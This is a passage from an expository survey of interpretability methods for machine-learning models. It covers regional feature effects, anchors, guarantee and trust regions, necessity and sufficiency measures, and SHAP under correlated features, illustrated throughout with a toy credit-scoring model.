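Neither search would flag account age, because its centred ICE curves are identical and the loss is zero from the start. To isolate the part of the spike where the slope is 10, an analyst would have to group inputs by their slopes and allow splits on account age. Even then, if the search makes one split at a time, the best first split, at 0.51, reduces the variance of the slope by only 2%, because each side still consists almost entirely of zeros. A rule that required an improvement of at least 5% would end the search there. If the search continued, splits at 0.50 and 0.52 would remove all the remaining variance. But if each group had to contain 40 people, as in several of the GADGET experiments, the analyst would need about 4,000 applicants before the band from 0.50 to 0.51 was likely to hold enough.

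A successful search would find regions with a perfectly uniform slope for both features. The two regions for loan length each contain half the inputs, while the region where account age has a slope of 10 contains 1%. The claim about secured loans therefore describes a conditional regularity, and the claim about account age describes a narrow sensitivity, although both are exact within their regions.

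The mean and standard deviation are not enough to make this distinction. A hypothetical feature whose slope is +4 for 0.5% of inputs, −4 for another 0.5% and zero for the rest has a mean slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the same as loan length. The mean absolute slope helps, because its square divided by the mean squared slope cannot exceed the share of inputs where the slope is non-zero. This ratio is 1 for loan length, so its slope must be non-zero almost everywhere. The ratio is 0.02 for account age and 0.01 for the hypothetical feature, which in both cases equals the true share. But it can be much lower than the true share if a few slopes are far steeper than the others, so a low ratio does not prove that the effect is rare. The ratio also doesn't show where the affected inputs are.

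Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GADGET works well when interactions are "not overly local". How large a region must be depends on how someone wants to use a claim about it, and the share of applicants in the region depends on who applies. If nearly all the lender's applicants had account ages between 0.50 and 0.51, a slope of 10 would describe most of them, but it would still hold only for changes in account age of less than 0.01.

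### Models made of conditional curves

Instead of explaining an existing model, one can train a model whose feature effects have explicit conditions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces *conditionally additive local models*, or CALMs. An ordinary additive model gives each feature one curve and adds up the curves' values. A CALM can give a feature several curves, and conditions on the other features determine which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

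The training procedure finds the conditions by fitting a flexible model and then running a REPID-style search for each feature whose heterogeneity is at or above the median. Heterogeneity is the root mean square distance between the centred ICE curves and their mean. For loan length, it is 0.115 over the whole population and 0 within each loan type. The procedure keeps only the sets of regions that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the flexible model, then fits the final curves to the data.

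A CALM could represent the credit model exactly, with one curve each for income and account age and two for loan length. The account-age curve would show how narrow the spike is, which a standard deviation would not. The plots still take some care to read, because changing one feature can switch another to a different curve. For instance, moving an applicant from a secured to an unsecured loan changes which loan-length curve applies. CALM plots use vertical lines to mark the points where these switches happen.

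CALMs were more accurate than an additive model with one curve per feature on 11 of 24 datasets. On the other 13, any difference was within the variation between repeated fits. This suggests that one curve per feature is often enough for good predictions, though missing a rare exception such as the spike would barely affect accuracy. Models that also included two-feature surfaces did better than CALMs on 11 datasets, so simple conditions did not capture every interaction. With up to two successive splits per feature, CALMs closed a median of 37% of the gap between additive models and XGBoost, a more flexible model, on regression tasks and 31% on classification tasks. They needed about eight extra curves on average.

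In one study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM plots and 34% using plots from a model with two-feature surfaces. All participants saw the two kinds of plot in the same order, so practice may account for some of the difference.

### Effects that change gradually

Dividing people into regions works well for loan length because its slope has only two values. If the slope instead rose steadily from −0.4 for applicants with an income of 0 to +0.4 for those with an income of 1, its standard deviation would be 0.23. Splitting the population at an income of 0.5 would reduce this to 0.12 in each half, and splitting it into four equal regions would reduce it to 0.06, but no finite number of regions would bring it to zero. The formula "slope = 0.8 × income − 0.4" would give the slope for every applicant.

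Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, look for such relationships. They divide the range of the feature under study into intervals and calculate the model's slope for each person in each interval, as for ALE. Within each interval, they fit an additive model that predicts the slope from the other features. Each curve in this second model shows how the effect of the feature under study changes with one other feature. In the example above, the curve for income would be a straight line. SAILS also tests whether each curve differs from a flat line and sorts the interactions by form, for instance by whether the curve is the same in every interval or changes only in scale.

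In simulations with nine independent features and only pairwise interactions, SAILS found the five features that interacted with the one under study and very rarely flagged the other three. It also classified the forms of the interactions correctly. Detection stayed reliable when features were correlated or when three or more interacted jointly, but classification got worse. Heiß and colleagues treat the test results as a heuristic because slopes calculated from a fixed model do not contain the random errors that the test assumes. They have not proved that the fitted curves approach the true interactions.

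They then applied SAILS to an XGBoost model of electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco. The model explained 92% of the variance in unseen data. The effect of solar radiation depended on every other feature. Low radiation raised predicted consumption when it was cold, and high radiation raised it when it was hot, which fits the demand for lighting, heating and cooling. The additive models explained an average of 96% of the variation in the slopes, so an analyst could describe that variation compactly even though no region had a constant effect.

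*GRANITE* (2026) combines the two approaches by splitting only to remove interactions among three or more features. In one example, a single split on x₃ left two formulas, −x₁ + 0.7·x₁·x₄ on one side and x₁ + 0.7·x₁·x₂ on the other. The slope in x₁ still varies within each region, but it depends on only one other feature.

### Errors in estimated curves

The figures for the credit model so far have used the whole population, and an analyst with a sample of n applicants would get slightly different ones. The estimated partial dependence slope for loan length is 0.4 times the difference between the shares of secured and unsecured loans in the sample, so its typical error is 0.4/√n. With 100 applicants, the typical error is 0.04, which is enough to make a line that should be flat slope slightly up or down. The slope for income is exactly 0.3 in any sample, because every ICE curve has that slope.

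In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) prove this more generally. They divide the expected squared error between an estimated curve and the true effect in the data-generating process into four parts. The first two are the model's systematic error and its variation across training sets. The other two are the systematic and random errors in estimating the curve from a finite sample. For partial dependence, the random estimation error is the variance of the ICE curves divided by the sample size n. After centring, it disappears for a feature that has no interactions in the model. For ALE with K intervals of equal count, the random estimation error grows roughly in proportion to K/n, because each interval contains only n/K people. With 100 applicants and 20 intervals, the loan-length slope in any one interval is estimated from about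 five people and has a typical error of 0.18.

Analysts have disagreed about whether to calculate these curves from the training data or from data held back for validation. Held-back data avoids one possible source of bias, but there is usually less of it. In simulations with additive models and XGBoost, the bias from using training data was negligible, even for deliberately overfitted models. The smaller size of the validation set mattered more, because it increased the variance of the curves. For an overfitted XGBoost model and 1,250 cases, the variance of one feature's ALE curve was 1.02 with the training data, 4.66 with a validation set of one fifth of the cases, and 0.66 with cross-validation, which trains five models and averages their curves. For partial dependence, the variance was 0.086 with the training data, 0.112 with the validation set and 0.046 with cross-validation. These tests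 covered only two types of model and a handful of features.

Averaging the curves of several models helps someone who wants to learn about the world, because it reduces errors peculiar to one model. An auditor of a deployed model needs to see those errors, because they affect the people the model scores. The auditor only needs to reduce the error that comes from using a finite sample, which more queries will do.

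### Regions found by chance

A search that tries every split on every feature can find groups that differ only by luck. Suppose an analyst has ten applicants and a table with 100 irrelevant yes-or-no columns, each filled in by coin toss. There is an 18% chance that at least one column perfectly separates the secured loans from the unsecured ones. If loan type were missing from the table, the search would choose that irrelevant column, and splitting on it would remove all the variation in the effect of loan length among these applicants. With 20 applicants, the chance of such a perfect separation falls to about 0.02%.

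Correlations between features can also lead GADGET to split on the wrong feature. In one experiment, the effect of x₁ depended on the sign of x₃, and x₁ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9. The search made its first split on the wrong feature in 30% of runs when it used a neural network's ICE curves, but always chose x₃ when it used the slopes from ALE.

Limits on group size and on the number of splits prevent some errors, but the analyst must choose them without knowing the right values. Herbinger and colleagues add a preliminary check called PINT, which repeats the same procedure many times: it shuffles the outcomes in the training data, retrains the model and measures the heterogeneity of each feature's effect. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the features and the outcome but preserves the correlations between features, so the results show how much heterogeneity can arise by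 chance. GADGET then considers only features whose effects are more heterogeneous in the original model than in 95% of the shuffled runs.

In one test of PINT, x₁ interacted with x₂, x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂, and x₄ was irrelevant. GADGET split only on x₁ and x₂ when it used PINT, but without it also split on x₃ and sometimes on x₄. In a separate test with no real effects, PINT flagged each feature about 5% of the time, as intended. It can flag too many features when they are strongly dependent and a false interaction is easier for the model to learn than the true one. PINT also leaves fewer features to search. For a spam filter with 57 features, a first screening and then PINT reduced the number to 12, and splitting the data into five regions removed 67% of the heterogeneity in those features' effects.

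Retraining the model is another check, since a region that appears in only one version is poor evidence about the process behind the data. The CALM experiments tested this on 376 features from the 24 datasets, using five overlapping training sets. All five models matched on whether to split a feature's effect for 77% of features, and on the full set of conditioning features for 71%. When the same rule recurred, its threshold usually moved very little. Both percentages include the many features that no model split, so they probably overstate how reliably the method reproduces a particular region.

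PINT and retraining both address interactions that a model learned by accident. If the lender's deployed model treats long unsecured loans differently because of noise in its training data, the difference still affects the people it scores. The auditor instead has to rule out that the region arose by chance from the sample of applicants used in the search. The simplest way is to draw new applicants, apply the split that the search chose, and measure the spread of the effect again. A split on the irrelevant column would almost certainly fail this test, because both of its groups would again contain slopes of +0.4 and −0.4. A split by loan type would pass with any number of new applicants.

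## Explanations that state where they hold

The searches described so far divide a whole population into regions, but someone who has received a single explanation usually wants to know only how far from their own input it stays correct. Several methods attach this scope to the explanation. Anchors do this for a decision, and *guarantee regions* and *trust regions* do it for a local formula.

### Anchors

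Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed anchors because readers of LIME explanations could not tell which other inputs an explanation applied to. For example, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and readers may wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in other reviews. The anchor for the same prediction is the rule that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier almost always labels it positive.

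An anchor A is a set of conditions that the input x meets. Two numbers describe it:

precision(A) = share of inputs meeting A that receive the same prediction as x,

coverage(A) = share of all inputs that meet A.

The analyst chooses the distribution of inputs. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's conditions fixed and draw the other feature values from real records. A rule qualifies as an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which they set at 0.95. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

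The table gives some rules that the refused applicant in the running example meets.

| Rule for refusal | Coverage | Precision | Share of all refused applicants who meet the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Income at most 0.5 | 50% | 94.8% | 55% |
| Loan length at most 0.5 | 50% | 98.4% | 57% |
| Income at most 0.5 and loan length at most 0.5 | 25% | over 99.9999% | 29% |
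| The same, and account age below 0.509 | 12.7% | 100% | 15% |

The rule "income at most 0.5 and loan length at most 0.5, so declined" is wrong for about one in 1.8 million people who meet it. Income and loan length together give people who meet the rule at most 0.35, and the account-age spike adds at most 0.1. They reach the 0.44 needed for approval only with a secured loan, an account age close to 0.51, and an income and loan length both very near 0.5. The refused applicant's income and loan length are that close to 0.5, so raising account age from 0.505 to 0.509 brings approval while both of the rule's conditions still hold.

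The rule and the counterfactual are both true, but they serve different people. A broker who wants to predict the lender's decisions can rely on the rule for a quarter of all applicants. The rule leaves out account age because it almost never matters among those applicants. The counterfactual doesn't help the broker, but this applicant needs it if the lender recorded the wrong account age. Neither statement shows what would happen to someone outside the rule. Meeting the rule's conditions is sufficient for refusal, but 71% of refused applicants don't meet them, and raising this applicant's income to 0.6 would take them outside the rule without getting them approved.

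Adding conditions usually raises precision and never raises coverage. In the table, removing the last exceptions from the two-condition rule halves its coverage. A broker would probably not accept that loss of coverage, but a reader who wants to draw strict conclusions about the model might, because anchors without exceptions are informative even about models of unlimited complexity, while anchors with exceptions may not be.

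Precision and coverage also depend on who applies. If the lender stopped offering unsecured loans, the precision of "loan length at most 0.5" would fall from 98.4% to 96.8%, and the precision of "income at most 0.5" would fall from 94.8% to 89.7%, even though the model would not change.

### The search for an anchor

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions available, so the method starts with the empty rule and creates candidates by adding one condition at a time. To compare them, it samples inputs that satisfy each candidate rule and checks the model's predictions. To avoid wasting queries on poor candidates, it keeps sampling from the candidate with the highest estimated precision and the rival with the highest plausible precision. It stops when the rival can no longer be better by more than a small tolerance. This is a *multi-armed bandit* algorithm,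 named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Ribeiro and colleagues keep the ten best rules at each step of the search, because a search that keeps only one can't undo a bad choice. They accept a rule as an anchor once the samples show with high confidence that its precision exceeds τ, and return the accepted rule with the largest coverage. Their explanations took a few seconds to a few minutes to compute.

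With τ at 0.95, this search would normally return "loan length at most 0.5" for the refused applicant, because that condition is enough by itself. It would add the income condition if the analyst raised τ to 0.99. Even with 10,000 samples, it would have only about a 0.6% chance of finding an exception to the two-condition rule.

A rule that matches the input exactly is always an anchor, though it covers almost nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that inputs near a decision boundary may have anchors that cover little more. For one person in a census dataset, the model predicted an income above $50,000 with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor had nine conditions. The refused applicant is also very close to a boundary but has a broad anchor, because the boundary is close only in the direction of account age, and only over a tiny range. A broad anchor is therefore not evidence that the prediction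 is far from changing.

### Boxes in which a local formula holds

An anchor describes where a decision stays the same, but not how the score responds to a feature. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, start with a local surrogate, such as a linear formula g fitted near the input, and look for a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which it remains accurate. The surrogate is *faithful* at a point x if |f(x) − g(x)| is below a tolerance ε, and the *purity* of a box is the share of its volume where the surrogate is faithful. The aim is to find the largest box around the input with a purity of, say, 99%.

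For the refused applicant, the gradient gives the formula

g = 0.40 + 0.3·(change in income) + 0.4·(change in loan length) + 10·(change in account age).

For secured loans, this formula is exact for every income and every loan length from 0 to 1, but only for account ages from 0.50 to 0.51. A tolerance of 0.01 widens the account-age range only slightly, to between 0.499 and 0.5105.

Finding the largest box is hard because a model can have many large boxes that barely overlap. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even approximating the largest box requires a number of queries that grows with the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways to choose half of 10 features and about 155 million ways to choose half of 30.

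Their algorithm therefore accepts a large box that passes a statistical test. It first finds an interval for each feature separately, holding all other features at the input's values. It then combines features into larger and larger groups, searching only within the limits already found. At each step, it samples points, marks them as faithful or not, and finds a large box that contains the input and no unfaithful points. It then draws new points from inside that box. If the surrogate fails at any of them, the algorithm adds those points to the unfaithful ones and searches again.

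If less than 99% of a box is faithful, the chance that 459 random points from it are all faithful is below 1%, because 0.99^459 is about 0.0099. The algorithm may test many boxes before one passes, so it uses stricter levels for the individual tests to keep the overall chance of error below 1%.

Havasi and colleagues tested their method on random forests trained on five datasets with 4 to 30 features. They compared it with a ball that grows outward from the input and a box that grows greedily, one side at a time. For the 30-feature dataset and linear surrogates, their boxes typically had a volume of 10^20.9 and the greedy boxes 10^6.2. In 30 dimensions, that ratio corresponds to sides about three times as long. Their method took about 245,000 queries per explanation and the greedy method 1.7 million. With 4 features, their method took 16,000. On artificial data with 10 features, their boxes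 contained 53% of the cluster of points around the input, compared with 14% for greedy boxes and 0.5% for balls.

They also tested whether a box can expose a misleading explanation. They took linear formulas that gave an important feature zero weight, and compared each with a model that ignored the feature and one that used it. The boxes extended much further along that feature when the model ignored it. The algorithm doesn't always find the largest box, which made one box small even though the formula was right, so a short side is weaker evidence than a long one.

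### Trust regions certified by queries

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for a cube centred on the input instead of a box. They measure the fidelity of an explanation at a point as 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| and want the largest half-width w for which fidelity is at least θ everywhere in the cube. The algorithm queries points in a candidate cube. If fidelity is at least θ at all of them, it tries a wider cube. Otherwise, it tries a width between the one that failed and the last one that passed. It skips points inside a cube that has already passed.

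It can choose the points in three ways. The simplest is to draw them uniformly. The second is to draw a few centres and sample around each, using more centres in later rounds. The third is an adaptive version of the second. After each round, it also drops the half of the centres with the best fidelity and makes more queries around the rest, where a failure is more likely. In the experiments, uniform sampling worked well up to about 100 features, while the adaptive version was best with tens of thousands.

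The cube is simpler to report than a box, but it has the same half-width for every feature. With a required fidelity of 0.99, the refused applicant's cube has a half-width of 0.0055. This is right for account age but doesn't show that the income slope holds over the full range. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their strategies could also certify boxes with unequal sides, though this would take more bookkeeping.

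The threshold matters as much as the shape. Their main experiments used θ = 0.75, which allows an error of 0.25. In the credit model, this threshold would give the cube a half-width of 0.02. At an account age of 0.525, the local formula would then predict a score of 0.60 and an approval, but the actual score is 0.35. The cube would therefore include points where the explanation gives the wrong decision, even though it meets its stated criterion.

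On an artificial model with a known answer, the certified widths were close to the true ones for up to 10,000 features, but sometimes exceeded them. With 10 features and 10,000 queries per cube, one strategy returned an average half-width of 0.117 when the true value was 0.1. An optimization toolbox adapted to the same task gave similar widths but was much slower. With 1,000 features, for example, it took 289 seconds instead of 14 or less.

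Reusing one explanation for everyone inside a trust region can also save work. On a dataset of home-loan applicants, this cut the queries for LIME explanations by about 80%. The criterion for reuse was loose, since a person counted as inside if the top 60% of their features, as ranked by LIME, fell within the limits. Newly computed explanations for people inside a region shared, on average, 85% of their top five features with the region's certified explanation, compared with 77% for people outside. The difference is small, so the edge of a trust region doesn't mark a sharp change in what influences the model.

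LIME's explanations usually held over wider regions than SHAP's. In one case, LIME's fidelity at the applicant's own input was only 0.87, whereas SHAP's fidelity at the input being explained is typically 1 but drops faster nearby. This resembles the trade-off between precision and coverage, since an explanation that fits one input less closely may fit more of its neighbours acceptably.

### What a certificate leaves open

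Suppose another applicant has the same income, loan length and secured loan but an account age of 0.3. The slope for account age is zero there, so the local formula predicts that account age makes no difference. This prediction is off by more than the tolerance of 0.01 for 1.8% of account ages, so a box covering the full range would have a purity of 98.2%. A test with 459 points would almost certainly reject it. If the spike were a tenth as wide, the purity would be 99.82%, which meets the 99% requirement, and the box would pass the test 44% of the time. The certificate would then be correct, even though the box would contain a spike as high as the original.

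Havasi and colleagues report that their boxes usually have a measured purity of about 99.99%, well above the required 99%. This leaves fewer possible hidden exceptions, though there may still be some. It also makes the boxes smaller than they could be. In an artificial test with 30 features, the sides were on average about half as long as the requirement allowed.

A trust region is meant to have no exceptions at all, but the guarantee is still probabilistic. For uniform sampling with Q queries, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that

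chance of certifying a region that fails by a margin of at least ε ≤ exp(−Q·F),

where F is the share of the region whose fidelity is within ε of the lowest value there. Consider a cube of half-width 0.25 around the applicant with an account age of 0.3, and a required fidelity of 0.99. The spike violates the requirement in 3.6% of the cube, so 100 uniform queries would miss it at most 2.7% of the time. If the spike were a tenth as wide, the limit for 100 queries would be 70%, and it would take 1,000 queries to bring it back to 2.7%.

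The analyst can't calculate this limit without knowing F, which depends on failures that the queries may have missed. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the fidelity values they observe, but those values don't reflect a narrow spike that every query missed. More queries make such an error less likely, but only an assumption about the model can rule it out. For example, if the analyst knows that the output can change no faster than a certain rate, they can certify a small region without any queries. For the refused applicant, this gives a radius of about 0.0005 at a tolerance of 0.01, roughly a tenth of the true safe half-width.

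Certificates based on random sampling are also better suited to people who arrive at random than to people who respond to the explanation. An applicant who learns that an account age of 0.51 leads to approval can wait until their account reaches that age. The one-in-1.8-million figure for exceptions to the anchor would then describe the original population, but not the applicants who wait.

### Necessary and sufficient features

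Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, place anchors in a more general framework. An analyst chooses a *context*, which is a distribution of inputs, and a *factor* c, which is a condition such as "income at most 0.5". For an outcome y, they define

probability of sufficiency = P(outcome is y, given that c holds),

probability of necessity = P(c holds, given that the outcome is y).

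An anchor's precision is its probability of sufficiency. Its probability of necessity, shown in the last column of the table above, is the share of cases with the same outcome that meet the rule. The two-condition rule is almost perfectly sufficient for refusal, but only 29% of refusals meet it.

Other writers measure necessity by how often the outcome disappears when the factor is absent. Watson and colleagues use a table of 100 imaginary loan applicants to show how much the two definitions can differ. Of the 15 who succeeded, 5 had a degree, so a degree was one-third necessary by their definition. Of the 50 without a degree, 40 failed, so it was 80% necessary by the other definition. They argue that the 80% figure describes how sufficient the lack of a degree is for refusal. It seems odd to call a degree largely necessary when two-thirds of the successful applicants didn't have one.

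Their algorithm, LENS, calculates the sufficiency of every candidate factor, keeps the simplest or otherwise preferred ones that reach a threshold, and reports their combined necessity. For the credit model, it could return two factors, having an unsecured loan and having both income and loan length at most 0.5, which together cover 73% of refusals. A higher threshold leaves fewer factors, which usually cover less. On 100 cases from a German credit dataset, LENS always reached a sufficiency of 0.9, while anchors fell short in 14%, not much above the 10% error rate their settings allowed. To be this reliable, LENS has to search every combination of features, which becomes impractical when there are many.

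*Feature importance* scores give neither of these probabilities. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for 200 cases from each of three datasets. The necessity test measured how often a counterfactual search could reverse the decision by changing only one top feature. The sufficiency test measured how often fixing that feature prevented a reversal when the search could change all the others. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing one of the top three features reversed the decision in less than half of cases, and often in less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed it almost every time. Fixing a top feature hardly ever prevented a reversal. Results for sufficiency were similar on a hospital dataset with 222 features.

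The main exception was a loan dataset that included a grade assigned by the lending company. Changing only the grade could nearly always reverse a decision once, but the grade's sufficiency was still usually below 20%. Higher-scoring features were also generally more necessary than lower-scoring ones, so the rankings had some meaning.

For example, loan type has the largest SHAP score for the refused applicant, but switching to an unsecured loan would still leave the applicant refused. Keeping the loan type at secured while varying everything else makes refusal less likely than in the whole population. Income and loan length both have scores of zero, but raising either could lead to approval.

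The tests were demanding in two ways. Changing 17 features at once gives a search many more options than changing one, so the comparison with the remaining features is weak evidence about any one of them. The sufficiency test also involves searching for a reversal anywhere, rather than measuring how often one occurs at random. Even the two-condition anchor fails that test, because changing account age reverses the refusal, yet it is over 99.9999% sufficient by Watson and colleagues' standard. Anyone who calls a feature "sufficient" therefore needs to specify whether exceptions are rare or absent.

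In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) criticize the experiment for testing only the top three features and each method's standard neighbourhood. They measure sufficiency by taking nearby inputs with the opposite outcome, giving them the original input's value for one feature, and counting how many switch. Suppose the neighbourhood included everyone the lender approves. The lender would refuse 59% of them if they had the applicant's loan length of 0.5, 33% if they had the applicant's income, and hardly any if they had the applicant's account age, which raises most people's scores. A neighbourhood containing only people close to the applicant could produce very different figures, so a necessity or sufficiency score also needs a stated scope.

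### Whether readers stay within the scope

A stated scope helps only if readers notice and use it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's output for new cases after seeing some of its predictions, first without explanations and then with one or two LIME explanations or anchors. They were to answer only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know". Two tasks used tabular data, on income and reoffending after prison. In the other two, a model answered questions about a photograph.

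| Task and number of explanations | Cases answered, LIME | Cases answered, anchors | Answers correct, LIME | Answers correct, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89% | 43% | 68% | 100% |
| Income, two | 79% | 62% | 90% | 87% |
| Reoffending, one | 55% | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Reoffending, two | 63% | 45% | 73% | 96% |
| First photograph, one | 72% | 32% | 58% | 93% |
| Second photograph, one | 54% | 27% | 76% | 99% |

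Anchors made people more cautious, and their answers were usually more accurate. For the first photograph, people with no explanation got 62% of their answers right. People with a LIME explanation answered far more often but slightly less accurately, as one would expect if they were applying the explanation where it didn't hold.

This caution also meant fewer correct predictions. After one explanation in the income task, people with LIME predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while people with anchors predicted 43% correctly and made no errors. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. In the reoffending task, people with one LIME explanation made almost no errors and more than twice as many correct predictions as people with one anchor.

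Even with clear conditions, people sometimes overgeneralized. When they saw a second anchor in the income task, they answered more cases and their accuracy fell to 87%. In separate simulations on the same data, an average anchor covered only about a tenth of cases. Unless the anchors in the study were much broader, people must have answered many cases that no anchor covered, perhaps by using the predictions they had already seen.

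A rule can also be too narrow to help people predict other decisions. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with examples in a system that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. One rule was that the system would have advised a normal dose if alcohol intake had been one unit or less. Buijsman reports that people who saw rules were better than those without explanations at identifying which factor had mattered, but no better at predicting the system's advice in other cases. People who saw two example cases did no better on either measure. The researchers suspected that the rules were too narrow because each applied to only one decision. Such a rule gives a threshold for one feature without stating the background, like telling the refused applicant that an income of 0.634 would have been enough.

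When an explanation doesn't state its scope, people tend to supply one themselves. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how people without technical training form an overall picture of a model from SHAP explanations of single predictions. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers, all using a spreadsheet-like interface. Participants became less confident in their understanding after the researchers examined it. Buijsman adds that people generalized from the individual explanations, usually incorrectly. The study did not test whether stating a scope would have prevented this. Readers of the 2026 CALM plots, which state when each curve applies, still got almost half the questions wrong.

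None of these experiments shows whether readers understand that a stated scope can contain exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues tested people on randomly chosen cases, which rarely include such exceptions. Someone who had learned the two-condition rule could predict almost every case it covers and still wrongly tell the refused applicant that account age makes no difference.

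## Which interventions and which inputs count

A claim that an effect is stable needs a stated scope, which is harder to choose when features are correlated. The features in the credit model are independent, so every combination of values can occur. But in most real datasets the features are correlated, and changing one alone can create an input that would never occur in practice.

### Combinations that never occur

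*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. An analyst who shuffles pregnancy status across the data will get predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the further examples of retired children and people who left school before they were born.

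A second small model shows how much this can matter. It has two features that are equal in all the data, x1 = x2, with values uniform between 0 and 1. They could be one quantity that two systems record separately. The output is

f = x1 + 5·max(0, x1 − x2 − 0.5).

The second term is zero unless x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5. That never happens in the data, so the output for every real input is x1.

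An analyst might want to know how much the output rises when x1 goes from 0.5 to 1. Partial dependence, which changes x1 for everyone and leaves x2 alone, gives 1.125. With x1 at 0.5, the second term is zero for everyone and the average output is 0.5. With x1 at 1, the second term is 5·(0.5 − x2) for the half of the population whose x2 is below 0.5, and zero for the rest. Its average is 0.625, so the average output is 1.625. With x1 at 1, a person with x2 = 0 would have an output of 3.5, although no real input has an output above 1.

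Accumulated local effects (ALE) give 0.5. They average slopes at real inputs, where x1 and x2 are equal, so the second term stays at zero and the slope is 1 everywhere from 0.5 to 1.

Both figures are correct. Partial dependence shows how much the average output would rise if someone overwrote x1 in every record and left x2 as it was. An engineer worried that one recording system might fail needs this figure, because such a failure would produce those records. ALE shows how the model responds to small changes in x1 around the inputs that occur. Over those inputs and changes, the effect of x1 is stable, and its slope is always 1. Over all pairs of values between 0 and 1, the slope is 6 for one pair in eight and 1 for the rest.

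The data contain no information about what the output should be when x1 and x2 are far apart, so training can produce a term like the second one by accident. Hooker and Mentch found that trained models behave oddly in such regions. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between two of the features. They trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases and ranked the features by how much shuffling each one increased the error. The correlated pair ranked above three features with the same true weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear models kept the right order because the true relation was also linear, so they continued it correctly outside the data.

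ALE reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because when two features are exactly equal, even the smallest change to one of them creates an unreal input. The model x1 + 10·(x1 − x2) also returns x1 for every real input, but its slope in x1 is 11, so ALE gives a rise of 5.5.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffles that change a feature only to values consistent with the other features. These shuffles measure the information a feature adds to the others. In the two-feature model, x2 determines x1, so a restricted shuffle would leave x1 unchanged and give it an importance of zero, even though the model's output for every real input is x1.

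### Breaking correlations or keeping them

SHAP requires the same choice when it fixes some features at known values and averages over the rest. *Interventional* averaging draws the remaining features from the whole population regardless of the known values, which breaks their correlations with the fixed features. *Conditional* averaging draws them only from cases that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

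The four models in the table have identical outputs on all the data. The SHAP scores are for the input x1 = x2 = 1, where the output is 0.5 above the population mean.

| Model | Rise from x1 = 0.5 to 1, partial dependence | The same rise, ALE | Interventional SHAP for x1 and x2 | Conditional SHAP for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 5·max(0, x1 − x2 − 0.5) | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.81 and −0.31 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
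| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x1 + 10·(x1 − x2) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional averages as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional averages are the right quantity. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding features are related in the world, and anyone with access to the program can change x1 without changing x2. On this view, conditional averaging is mistaken about a model that outputs x1, because it gives half the credit to x2, which the model never uses, when knowing x2 reveals x1.

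Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which interventional scores came closer to the correct answer. This adds little to the argument, because they took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the mean, which is exactly what interventional averaging gives for a linear model.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues for conditional averaging on the grounds that training does not control how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, so that behaviour should not affect the explanation of an ordinary prediction. The first two models in the table make the same prediction for every real person, yet interventional SHAP gives x2 a score of −0.31 in one model and 0 in the other.

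One test used artificial data with 20 features, in which outliers differed from other cases only in that their first five features broke the usual correlations. A detector found all the outliers. A correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores, but interventional SHAP did not do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

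In another experiment, Frye and colleagues retrained an income classifier to reduce its dependence on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional score stayed similar. They conclude that interventional scores can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. But zero is a reasonable answer if the question is whether editing the entry for sex would change the output. The conditional score is more useful to an auditor who suspects that other features stand in for sex, though it doesn't show whether the model uses sex directly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still assigned importance to body mass index.

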